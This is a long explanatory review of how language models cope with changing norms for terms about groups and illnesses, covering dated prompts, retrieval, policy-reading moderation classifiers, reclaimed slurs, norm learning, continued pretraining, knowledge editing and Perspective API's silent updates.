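Dated training may still help by lowering a model's confidence in answers that are likely to be out of date. Dhingra and colleagues asked about each year from 2019 to 2029 and measured the model's confidence in the answer that had been right in 2018. Confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for those that had not. If this carried over to terms, a model would have less confidence in the current name for a condition that had already been renamed twice than in a name that had lasted a century. It still couldn't supply the next name, but its lower confidence would be a reason to check the current one.

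### A date in the prompt

Most models have no separate input for dates, so an operator has to write today's date in the system prompt. The model can then compare it with its training cut-off. If Claude Fable 5.1, which has training data to June 2026, receives a prompt dated 5 December 2026, it can calculate that about five months are missing. It can then warn the user that usage may have changed, or search if it has the tools. The operator should probably state the cut-off too, since the model may lack that information.

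The date alone adds nothing to what the model knows about those five months and does little to bring out what it knows about earlier years. On average, naming a year barely improved the accuracy of the attitude estimates that Saha and colleagues collected. With dated prompts, the models got the direction of large shifts right in 82% to 94% of cases for questions about family and life priorities, but in only about half for democracy and social inequality, which is no better than chance.

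These results are a good reason not to rely on "write as of December 2026" to modernise a model's vocabulary. They are weaker evidence against putting the date in a system prompt, because the models had to answer with percentages and the tests didn't measure whether they would hedge or look something up. A fair test would give a model a search tool and a term whose acceptability changed after the model's cut-off, then count how often it looked the term up with and without the date.

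Hedging also has drawbacks. Few words change in acceptability in any five months, so if a model attached a warning to every term for a group or illness, nearly all the warnings would be unnecessary. Warnings also don't belong in the text of a letter or leaflet, where the model has to choose a word. They would be more useful in a note to the user beside the draft, and only for terms with a history of change or dispute.

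### Writing in the voice of the past

A prompt can help more when it describes the writer as well as the year. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chronologic* with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and calls for an answer in the manner of a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way, whereas a colonial commission in 1882 had credited Macaulay's advocacy. The difference between these accounts has at least as much to do with who was writing as with the forty years between them.

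In 1969, Black Americans were divided over three names for themselves, so a model told to write as of that year would still have three defensible choices.

When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 descriptions that belonged to other questions, its score fell by about 14 points on writing tasks and by 6 or 7 on gap-filling and knowledge tasks, so the model was clearly using the descriptions. But the experiment didn't compare correct descriptions with no description, so some of the difference may be because the wrong descriptions misled the model.

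Current models can imitate a period's style closely. A separate model trained to date texts placed GPT-6 Astra's answers an average of four years later than the requested year. It placed answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 79 years too late, and talkie's about 13 years too late, although nearly all of talkie's training text came from before 1931. On the writing tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 71, talkie 33 and GPT-4o 26, while real period passages average 90.

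The remaining problem is that models caricature the period. Underwood and colleagues found that they exaggerate whatever distinguishes it from the present, with too many "thees" and "thous" and implausibly pious women. The study did not count slurs, but the same tendency could easily lead a model to write more of them into a Victorian character's dialogue than Victorian novelists did. A writer could reduce this by having the model compare its draft with real passages from the period. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time.

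Models trained only on old text are better suited to measuring how likely a phrase was at the time. Talkie gave the highest probability to the authentic wording in 39.5% of gap-filling questions, compared with 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model that assigns low probability to period phrasing. But talkie's makers warn that its output can be offensive, as one would expect from a model of 1930 writing, so it is a poor choice for answering the public.

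### Summarising and quoting old documents

Writing about the past usually involves two dates, and a single instruction about the year can't cover both. For the doctor's letters of 1955, the historian needs current terms in the summary and the doctor's own terms in the quotations. A good summary would say that the letters concern children with Down syndrome, and quote "mongolism" at least once with a note on how the term was regarded at the time. The historian will also need the old term to search other archives from the period.

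If the letters also contain a word that was already an insult in 1955, the summary should not excuse it as normal for the time. Whether to print the word in full depends on the publication's rules. A model that shortens it should do so visibly, with dashes or a note.

A prompt can tell the model to write for readers in 2026, leave quotations from 1955 unchanged, and explain any term whose standing has changed since then. In training on dated texts, a single date prefix for the whole text would give the quotation and the sentence around it the same date. Rosin and Radinsky note that temporal attention can give different words in one text different dates, which would allow 1955 for the quotation and 2026 for the sentence around it, but they tested it only on texts in which every word had the same date.

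## Can the current norm be supplied at the time of use?

When a norm changes after a model's training data ends, the model needs to be given the new norm itself, because a date in the prompt doesn't show what changed. The model can look the norm up, the operator can state it as a rule, or other people in the conversation can make it clear by what they say. None of this changes the weights, so the habits the model learned in training still affect its output and can conflict with the new information.

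### Looking a word up

Suppose a model's training data ended in October 2022, and in 2026 a clinic manager asks it for a waiting-room notice about monkeypox vaccination. The model has a search tool, but it needs some sign that the name has changed before it would check the name. The request contains no such sign, because the manager used the only name in the training data. The model may still come across the new name by chance if it searches for the vaccine schedule and finds recent pages that say "mpox". If it writes the notice without searching, it will use the old name.

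If the model searches for the name, the results may include news from the summer of 2022, the WHO's announcement that November, articles from the following year that use both names, and a laboratory page that correctly says "monkeypox virus". The model has to work out which pages are current, who names the disease, and that the virus kept its name. It then has to write "mpox" every time the disease comes up, although its training data never contained the word. If noticing, finding, choosing and writing each succeeded independently 90% of the time, the notice would be right only about 66% of the time.

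This is still an easy case, because one announcement settles it. When a community is divided over a term, a search mostly finds the views of people who publish web pages. A model that looked up "Latinx" might find many universities and magazines that use the word and miss the surveys in which hardly any Hispanic adults said they had used it to describe themselves. A search about autism could return the American survey or the Dutch one, which found opposite preferences.

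An operator can use an ordinary program to compare each draft with a list of terms whose standing has changed, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to identify them. When the program finds one, it can add the list's entry to the model's input and ask for a revision. For "monkeypox", the entry would give the new name, the date of the change, the WHO as the source and the exception for the virus.

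Such a list needs dates and separate senses, and existing lists handle both poorly. Franzese and colleagues describe the standard lists of offensive words as static, with no record of how a word's senses changed. They took definitions for their own lexicon from Wiktionary but found the dates on its quotations too sparse to use.

The quotations in a dictionary entry can also mislead a model. Franzese and colleagues asked a small Qwen model whether each candidate word had both an offensive and an inoffensive sense. The model kept 97% of the words when given quotations and two worked examples, but only about a fifth when given definitions alone. The researchers attribute this to the quotations, because the model gave too much weight either to offensive ones or to neutral ones when there were more of them. But they also removed the worked examples, so the examples may have contributed.

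### Does the model follow what it finds?

Even a good dictionary entry helps only if the model follows it. Franzese and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the words from the model, which an operator can't do when the model has to write them. They therefore did not measure how often a model ignores a definition in favour of its own associations.

An experiment on hate speech gives a better idea of whether a model will follow a retrieved document that conflicts with its training. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) describe a moderation system built by their employer, Contextual AI, which sells retrieval software. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The system stores a hate speech policy as separate passages. For each post, it retrieves the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which decides whether the post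 breaks the policy and explains why. For a post that said Muslims belonged in a zoo, the model cited the policy's rule against comparing people to animals and its protection of religious groups.

The researchers used templates to write 1,380 test posts about Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters). They added all three groups to the policy's list of protected groups, then removed one at a time, so that attacks on that group no longer broke the policy.

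| Group removed from the policy | Attacks on Trump voters flagged | Attacks on furries flagged | Attacks on homeless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Trump voters | Now allowed | 98% | 99% |
| Furries | 86% | Now allowed | 99% |
| Homeless people | 85% | 98% | Now allowed |

After each removal, the system correctly allowed 97% to 99% of the posts about that group. Before the edit, it had flagged nearly all of the attacks among those posts, so the model was following the document. But removing homeless people from the list also made the system miss more attacks on Trump voters, whom the policy still protected. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping wording in the policy caused this. An operator who changes the entry for one word should therefore retest the others.

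The results for adding groups are less impressive. The system's F1 on the new posts was 0.972, but OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.968 with its default settings and no edit. Attacks written from templates are easy to recognise whoever they target. Contextual AI had also trained the system's language model to rely on supplied documents over its own knowledge, and a general assistant may not follow them as readily.

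### Changing word choice directly

An earlier method avoids the question of whether the model will accept what it reads. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, gave a language model two stores of online comments, one toxic and one harmless. Before the model writes each word, the system finds passages in both stores that resemble the text so far and checks which words came next in them. It then adjusts the model's probabilities:

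new probability ∝ model's probability × (probability in the harmless store ÷ probability in the toxic store)^α

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The earlier model writes a new term 38% of the time and an old one 62%. Suppose that in similar passages the harmless store gives the new term a probability of 60% and the old one 20%, while the toxic store gives them 10% and 40%. The ratio of harmless to toxic probability is then 6 for the new term and 0.5 for the old one. With α at 0.5, the model would write the new term 68% of the time, and with α at 1, 88%.

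GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, continued each of 10,000 harmless prompts in 25 ways. The average toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation fell from 0.39 to 0.22, and the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 25% to 4%. The operator can add or delete comments in either store and see the effect immediately.

The labels in the stores still date from a particular time, so somebody would have to relabel the comments when a norm changed. People also insult groups by name, so the toxic store would contain many group names, and the method could make a model avoid a name altogether. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which the operators of commercial models rarely have.

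*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu could apply a similar idea to moderation by looking up earlier decisions. A model summarises a new post and keeps six to eight of its most suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label. Suppose nine cases qualify, five labelled low-risk and four safe. The post is labelled low-risk, but if moderators relabel one of the five as safe, the next identical post will be labelled safe. No language model makes the final decision, so that step doesn't have to overcome outdated norms learned in training.

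The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which changed label when the policy changed. At best, precision for a category was 86.8% and recall was 90.1%. The posts stayed the same, as they would in a study that relabelled old posts to detect a changed norm. But these labels followed a platform's policy, so they aren't evidence of what its users thought.

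The system depends on people relabelling enough cases. The summarising model is also frozen. If it mistakes a newly coded insult for an innocent word, it may leave it out of the summary, and the search will then look for the wrong cases.

### Classifiers that read their rules

A conventional toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled under a policy, without being given the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that each take a written policy and a text as input, reason about how the policy applies, and return a decision. An operator can add a rule about "gammon" and apply it to posts the same day. OpenAI recommends the models when a harm is new or changing, or when an operator has too few examples to train a classifier. Both are usually true of a newly offensive word.

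OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models were given several policies at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b applied all of them correctly to 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5% for the model it was built from. The measure is strict, since a model that got each of five policies right 86% of the time would score about 47%. For another test, on texts from 2022, OpenAI had to adapt one of its policies because the policy had changed since people labelled the texts.

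OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reads a policy, and that reading the policy for every post is slow and expensive. In its own services, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model examines. These classifiers can themselves be out of date. If one learned "gammon" only as a word for ham, the insult may never reach the model that has the new rule.

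Later systems also report which rule a text breaks. *LPG* (2026) describes a model that identifies a text's purpose, selects the relevant items from a numbered policy, and lists the numbers of any it finds violated. *AdaGuard* (2026) does something similar for records of what AI agents have done. Its middle-sized model was right 89.3% of the time on one test and 71.8% on another. The rule number makes it much easier for an operator who has just added a rule about a word to see whether that rule caused a surprising decision.

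### How detailed should the rules be?

General models can also apply a platform's rules without special training. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and tested several models on them. They gave the models a short description of each label, then added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules with exceptions, or both. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, F1 was 0.60 for Gemini 3.5, 0.52 for Gemma 4 and 0.41 for GPT-5.6, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system.

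Only about 27 of those 1,000 posts were harmful, so a few decisions could change the models' ranking. Six of Bluesky's nine main labels concern nudity, sex, gore or self-harm, and none is about a particular word. The test is good evidence that detail helps, but weaker evidence of how well the models would apply a rule about terms.

Examples of past decisions worked about as well as rules. With the best method of choosing examples, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59, but at about three times the cost and time. An operator could therefore start with a written rule on the day a norm changes and use examples only for cases the rule doesn't settle.

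Majumdar and colleagues also asked two models which rules had led to their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited. When the two disagreed over whether a post was rude, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the exceptions to it. An exception for quotations or reclaimed words might therefore affect one model's decisions much more than another's.

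Some models hardly respond to a policy. Llama Guard, a version of Llama that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary model it was built from. Llama Guard still scored lower when it was given the full policy.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested rules that contradict a model's habits. They first had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, decide whether to remove or allow 500 posts without a policy. They then supplied a policy that was stricter or more lenient than the models' own decisions. The models changed between 48% and 73% of the decisions that counted as conflicts with the new policy. When the models kept the old answer, they gave it an average probability of 63% to 95%, so they were not simply undecided.

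Those percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of obedience, because some of the decisions should not have changed. Without a policy, Llama allowed 127 posts. Barreto and colleagues counted all of them as conflicts with the stricter policy, which was to remove slurs, derogatory language and offensive content. But their subgroup results imply that 99 of the 127 had been labelled neither hateful nor offensive, so leaving those up was presumably correct. Under the stricter policy, Llama removed 61 of the 127, including at least 33 of those 99. It seems to have applied the policy to posts that the policy didn't cover.

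### When the rule depends on the speaker

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test of written policy, because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and hostile from another. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on the 300 *IYKYK* posts, which members of the affected communities had labelled. Four of the systems were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The ninth was Perspective API, which is now being retired.

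The task was to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and the correct answer was the majority view of the annotators when they assumed the author belonged to the group. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Across all three slurs, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For example, a system that called half the posts reclaimed would have a κ of 0.30 if it was right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had chosen them at random. κ was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system and at best 0.04.

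Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. But its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, and the researchers had to treat its "harmful request" verdict as "derogatory", so the result is better evidence of how it works on posts than of how well it does its intended job.

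Whether a system was built for moderation made no consistent difference. Chance and Chang found that it mattered more whether the system took its policy from the prompt, because the operator could then at least try to correct the system. Operators had no such option with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard in this test.

For the models that answer in words, the researchers compared a bare instruction with a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. They also changed the explanations more than the decisions. The models repeated the definition whichever answer they gave: "reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why uses of the n-word were derogatory.

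Unlike the bare prompt, the longer prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the author's identity, which an operator usually lacks, rather than from the definitions.

ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, shows how a model's score can improve without its judgement improving. It estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy, and the researchers counted any post above 0.5 as derogatory. When they stated in the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study.

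| Average fall in ShieldGemma's score | Reclaimed uses | Derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| n-word | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| b-word | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The scores fell for both kinds of use. Overall, they fell about twice as far for reclaimed uses, but they fell almost equally for the two uses of the n-word, and for the b-word they fell further for uses that were not reclaimed. Most of the posts were reclaimed uses, and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, so lowering all the scores was bound to correct more errors than it introduced. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have given an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's even with the added statement. An operator who looked only at the rise in F1 from 0.45 to 0.64 would conclude that the model had understood the exception, and would probably not notice that it had become more likely to miss real abuse.

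The systems in this study date from about 2024 and are well behind today's best models, and several are small. The annotators often disagreed, which limits how well any system could match their majority view. Chance and Chang tested only one set of definitions and did not test retrieval or examples from the communities. Newer models may well do better on posts that contain clues to the speaker, but without such clues, no model can work out from the text who wrote a post. Chance and Chang suggest sending these cases to human reviewers, which helps only if the reviewers know more about the author than the model does.

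A model can apply most rules about terms by looking only at the sentence it is writing. One example is the rule "write 'mpox' for the disease and keep 'monkeypox virus' for the virus".

### Learning a norm from other people's behaviour

Communities often don't write their norms down, and newcomers learn them from how people react. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms this way. Two agents running on GPT-5 nano discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model that benefited from hearing their reasoning. The two agents shared a hidden norm, and if the newcomer broke it, they answered only "No response."

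The 48 norms were arbitrary, so the newcomer could not have learned them in training. Some required a symbol or a closing phrase, and others required an invented word in place of a real one, such as "drendal" for "and" or "plok" for "therefore". The newcomer sometimes took part and sometimes only watched. One version's only help was a record of the last ten discussions. It mostly failed to learn the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%.

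The researchers then added a separate step in which another model compared the newcomer's draft with the other agents' messages and edited it to fit. The simplest version, which edited the draft without first stating a rule, followed the norm about 61% of the time on average. Averaged over all versions, drafts edited by Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with about 35% for those edited by GPT-5 nano or Qwen3 8B. A version that first wrote the rule down and then applied it reached 63% with Gemma 4 but only 12% and 6% with the other two, probably because a mistake in the written rule spoiled every later edit.

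Models were worse at replacing one word with another, the task most like adopting a new term, than at adding a word. They followed replacement norms about 30% of the time, and norms that required an invented word at a fixed place about 45% of the time. They replaced "therefore" in 39% of cases but "and" in only about 12%. An answer counted as a success only if the old word never appeared. If an answer would normally contain "and" ten times and the model replaced each one with a probability of 90%, it would succeed only 35% of the time. A leaflet that names an illness ten times has the same problem, although searching the finished text would find any old terms the model missed.

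Models also copied behavior that was not part of the norm. Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol. Models that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits, and many models copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. When one model wrote out the rule, it correctly included the required symbol but wrongly added a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

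Giving the habits a downside did not help. The researchers limited answers to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Even the versions with Gemma 4 lost more than half of both their accuracy and their norm-following. Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier studies found they do it less when copying has a downside.

An assistant that reads an office's messages to learn its vocabulary could make the same mistake. It might correctly learn the team's word for its clients but also pick up an outdated word that only one colleague uses. The experiment may underestimate what models can do in an office, because real colleagues usually give more information than "No response." and real terms have meanings and a history that invented words lack. The researchers never told the newcomer the rule, because following a stated rule would have been a different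 test. An operator has no reason to withhold the rule, and can ask the team which terms it uses and put the answer in the system prompt.

### Can training make a model less responsive?

A stated preference is useful only if the model can act on it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that training a model towards one view can weaken its ability to adopt the opposite view on request. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then instructed the trained models to answer from the other side.

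Before this training, the models could usually take either side when instructed. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction said, even on topics the training had not covered. Their free-form answers changed later, so for a time a model could still argue for a view after it had stopped choosing the matching option.

To check whether the models were unable to comply or were able to but didn't, the researchers asked them only to identify which answer matched the requested view. The models mostly couldn't. After a little extra training on that task, Llama improved from near zero to over 90%, both at identifying the answer and at giving it on request, while mostly keeping its trained default. The prompts for the two tasks were worded similarly, so some of the improvement may be practice with that kind of prompt.

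The study concerns values, and choosing a word is probably easier than arguing from a collectivist point of view, which takes some understanding of collectivism. When a user writes "please say 'person with autism'", the model can copy the phrase from the request. The study's training was also more one-sided than a real assistant's would be. But a developer who trains a model firmly towards "autistic person" should check that it can use "person with autism" when a user asks for it.

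### When should a model adopt a user's own word?

Dierking and colleagues argue that a model should set aside a default once it learns something relevant about the user. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, but should stop when it learns that the user is vegan. Word choice is a little different because it can affect people other than the user.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that a word is much easier for a model to predict once it has appeared in the text. A model is therefore likely to copy a user's term, such as "mongolism". No published study seems to have measured how often current assistants do this with terms for groups, or whether users want them to.

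The clearest case is a user who says how they want to be described, but that preference covers only that user. If a woman calls herself a "person with autism" and adds that her brother calls himself autistic, the model can use each person's own term. An assistant that remembers preferences between conversations should also let her update a saved preference, since it can go out of date.

People may use an outdated term without preferring it. Suppose a mother in her seventies asks which services are available for her son, who has "mental retardation". She may have learned the term from a doctor and never thought about it since. The model could use "intellectual disability" in its answer and mention once that older records may use her term. She needs the current term to search for services and may need the old one to understand her son's file. A paragraph about why the old term is now offensive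 would not help her find services and could easily feel like a reprimand.

If the same mother is writing a memoir, a model that edits her spelling should keep the terms she uses, because the words are hers. If she is writing a leaflet for other parents, there is good reason for the model to suggest the current term, because those readers did not choose the old one. The model can put the suggestion in a note beside the draft and let her decide.

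Reclaimed slurs need more caution. If a user calls himself queer, the model can use the word too, because outsiders can use it politely. If he uses the f-slur for himself and his friends, the model doesn't have to object, but it shouldn't repeat the word. Reclaimed use depends on the speaker belonging to the group, and a language model doesn't. It can answer his question well without the slur.

When a user calls a place by a contested name, such as the Gulf of America, using the same name avoids a pointless argument if the question is about fishing or the weather. It becomes misleading when the question is about the name itself. If a user asks what the gulf is officially called, the model should give both names and say who uses each, whichever name the user chose. Likewise, the model can write "monkeypox" throughout a letter at the user's request, but it should say no if the user asks whether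 that is still the WHO's name for the disease.

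## What does retraining fix, and what does it disturb?

A developer has to change a model's weights to change how it behaves without instructions or retrieved documents. There are four quite different ways to change them.

Training from scratch builds a new model on a new collection of text and then repeats the post-training. Continued pretraining takes much less computation because it trains an existing model further on recent text. A developer can also collect new judgements without changing the training text, either comparisons for a reward model or labels for a toxicity classifier. Knowledge editing adjusts selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, such as who holds an office.

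| Method | Words the model writes | Words it understands | Words it penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Partly, since old text may still outweigh new | Yes, if the new use is common enough | Only with new judgements |
| Continued pretraining | Partly, and later preference training may undo it | Yes | Only where the fault was not knowing the word |
| New comparisons or labels | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
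| Knowledge editing | Untested for terms | Probably, one word at a time | Untested for terms |

If "gammon" means only ham in a moderation model's training data, the model needs text in which people use the word as an insult. If the data includes the insult but raters labeled it acceptable, the model needs new labels, which more recent news articles won't provide.

### Recent data or more data?

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) separate these two needs well in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*. They collected Reddit comments from each month between March 2017 and February 2020 and trained BERT to predict which of five political forums a comment came from. The task doesn't involve toxicity or terms whose acceptability changes, but its labels are certain because every comment comes with the name of its forum.

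BERT scored 5.09% higher on average when trained on 20,000 labelled comments from the same month as the test than when trained on 20,000 drawn from all 36 months. Recent unlabelled text helped much less. Extra pretraining on a million news comments from the test month improved word prediction by 1.03% compared with a million from mixed months, and did not clearly improve predictions of which forum a comment came from. Much of the improvement in word prediction was on names in the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh, a judge whom all five forums were discussing. Recent unlabelled text could similarly teach a classifier that people are talking about a word, but not whether moderators now object to it.

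The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how much extra data would make up for not having recent data. Macro F1 was 43.2 with 20,000 comments from mixed months and 45.4 with 20,000 from the right month. Reaching 45.4 with mixed months would have taken about 52,000 comments. With 2,000 comments from the right month, the equivalent was only about 3,000 mixed comments.

This advantage faded quickly. A model trained on one month of comments beat the mixed model by only 1.11% on the following month's comments, and by December 2019 the model trained on April 2017 was 8.3% worse than the mixed model. An operator can only train on past data, so 1.11% is the more realistic gain. That figure may slightly understate the gain, because the mixed model was also trained on comments from later months, which an operator wouldn't have.

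Throwing away older labels is therefore a bad idea. Classifiers trained on only one year of the Persian tweets in *ParsHate* also did worse overall, probably because they had too few examples. An operator would do better to keep the old posts and relabel the ones that contain a word whose acceptability has changed.

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) tested abuse detection directly in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They split each of five collections of posts in two ways, once at random and once with the oldest posts for training and the newest for testing. Both splits kept the share of abusive posts constant, so a change in that share can't explain the results, although it could explain those for the Italian tweets.

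On English tweets from 2013 to early 2016, F1 was 83.3 when the training and test data were split at random and 66.3 when they were split by date. A model previously trained on hate speech lost less overall, but the share of abusive tweets it caught still fell from 84% to 40%. Most of the newer abusive tweets were about an Australian cooking programme that the older tweets hardly mentioned. In a Chinese dataset collected with general search terms such as "feminism", F1 fell by only 0.7 points, although the posts covered eight years. Training on newer tweets would have fixed most of the English model's errors, but those errors occurred mainly because its training data contained little about the programme's contestants.

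Jin and colleagues also describe a 2022 study that is more closely related to usage norms. In it, McGillivray and colleagues listed words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020, and used them to improve a classifier trained on a smaller, older set of posts. If this works more widely, a good list of changed words could save an operator a lot of relabelling.

### Learning new text without losing the old

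A language model can also learn from new text as it arrives. Lazaridou and colleagues updated their model on news articles in date order. Perplexity on newly common words fell 40%, from 110 to 66, while perplexity on all words fell about 1%. Adjusting less than a thousandth of the weights worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them. However, the updated model became worse at predicting older text, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

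The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old text in with the new. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 successive web crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024. Without replay, the models forgot a lot about the earlier crawls. The best version split each round's training evenly between new pages and pages from all earlier rounds. It nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, and needed 2.6 times less computation.

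Replay improved predictions of answers about mathematics but worsened them for programming, where old advice goes out of date. A term that has been replaced is more like the programming advice. In the earlier corpus of three periods, the new term was used 90% of the time by recent writers and 38% of the time overall. In a mix of half recent text and half replay, it would be used 64% of the time. Without replay the figure would be 90%, but the model might get worse at handling the older usage, which the historian with the doctor's letters needs.

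The newest crawl also reflects current usage imperfectly. Li and colleagues found that their models often predicted Wikipedia's facts for a given month best after training on crawls from years later.

A more recent study suggests that retraining can largely preserve a model's general abilities. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models on educational web pages crawled after each model's cut-off. Five of the six then did better on questions about later news, and every model's average score on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its earlier value. Training on six billion words and word fragments from carefully selected pages worked about as well as training on 40 billion from a looser selection.

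Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. Across all the training runs, the models lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each one they gained. On true-or-false questions about later events, one model went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses that came out differently the second time, since guessing gets half of such questions right. A developer who teaches a model "mpox" this way should still retest other terms, because an average could easily hide worse results on a few of them.

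The new knowledge survived later training on example answers. Preference training then improved results for one of the two models tested and slightly worsened them for the other. Öncel and colleagues measured knowledge of events, not choice of words. Preference training probably matters more for word choice, especially if the developer reuses an old reward model.

### Editing one word

Knowledge editing looks well suited to a renamed disease, because only the name has changed. Its bad reputation comes from the effects of making many edits. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that two established methods badly damaged models' arithmetic and reasoning when used to change thousands of facts at once, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested declined in the long run. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that each edit slightly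 shifts the probabilities of unrelated outputs, and that these shifts add up.

Newer methods preserve a model's general abilities better. The method introduced in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* kept nearly all of them after 10,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) kept over 96% of the average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits in a row by changing only entries that the model stores under short sequences of words.

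Updating terms whose acceptability has changed would probably take dozens of edits, not thousands, so accumulated damage is probably not the main worry. The harder problem is that these methods are designed to change facts rather than word choice. A model edited to answer "mpox" when asked for the disease's name may still write "monkeypox" in a leaflet. An edit that changed the word everywhere might wrongly change "monkeypox virus" too.

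### The classifier that changed without notice

The best-documented case of an updated classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scored short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. The *New York Times* and other publishers used it on readers' comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

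Researchers also used Perspective API. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to remove toxic text from training data, and 61 to grade what language models wrote.

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't choose a version, and there was no full record of the changes. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

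*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by having Perspective rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Many researchers use the set to test whether a language model continues the openings offensively. Perspective had scored 21,744 of them as toxic by September 2020. In February 2023, it scored 11,676 as toxic, a fall of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 openings had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way.

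The examples suggest that Jigsaw was mostly correcting mistakes, not that society had become more tolerant. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that defined arthropods dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Nobody had found either offensive in 2020. Openings that became toxic included vulgar compound words that the older version had apparently failed to detect. Some of the openings that became non-toxic contained "black" or "white". Standards may have changed for these, but scores alone can't show whether they did or Jigsaw corrected a mistake.

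The updates also changed how language models compared with one another. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, about six months after HELM launched, 13 models' results changed and 24 models moved in the ranking, one of them from 35th place to 23rd. The average worst-case score for a separate method of making models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, though the text had not changed.

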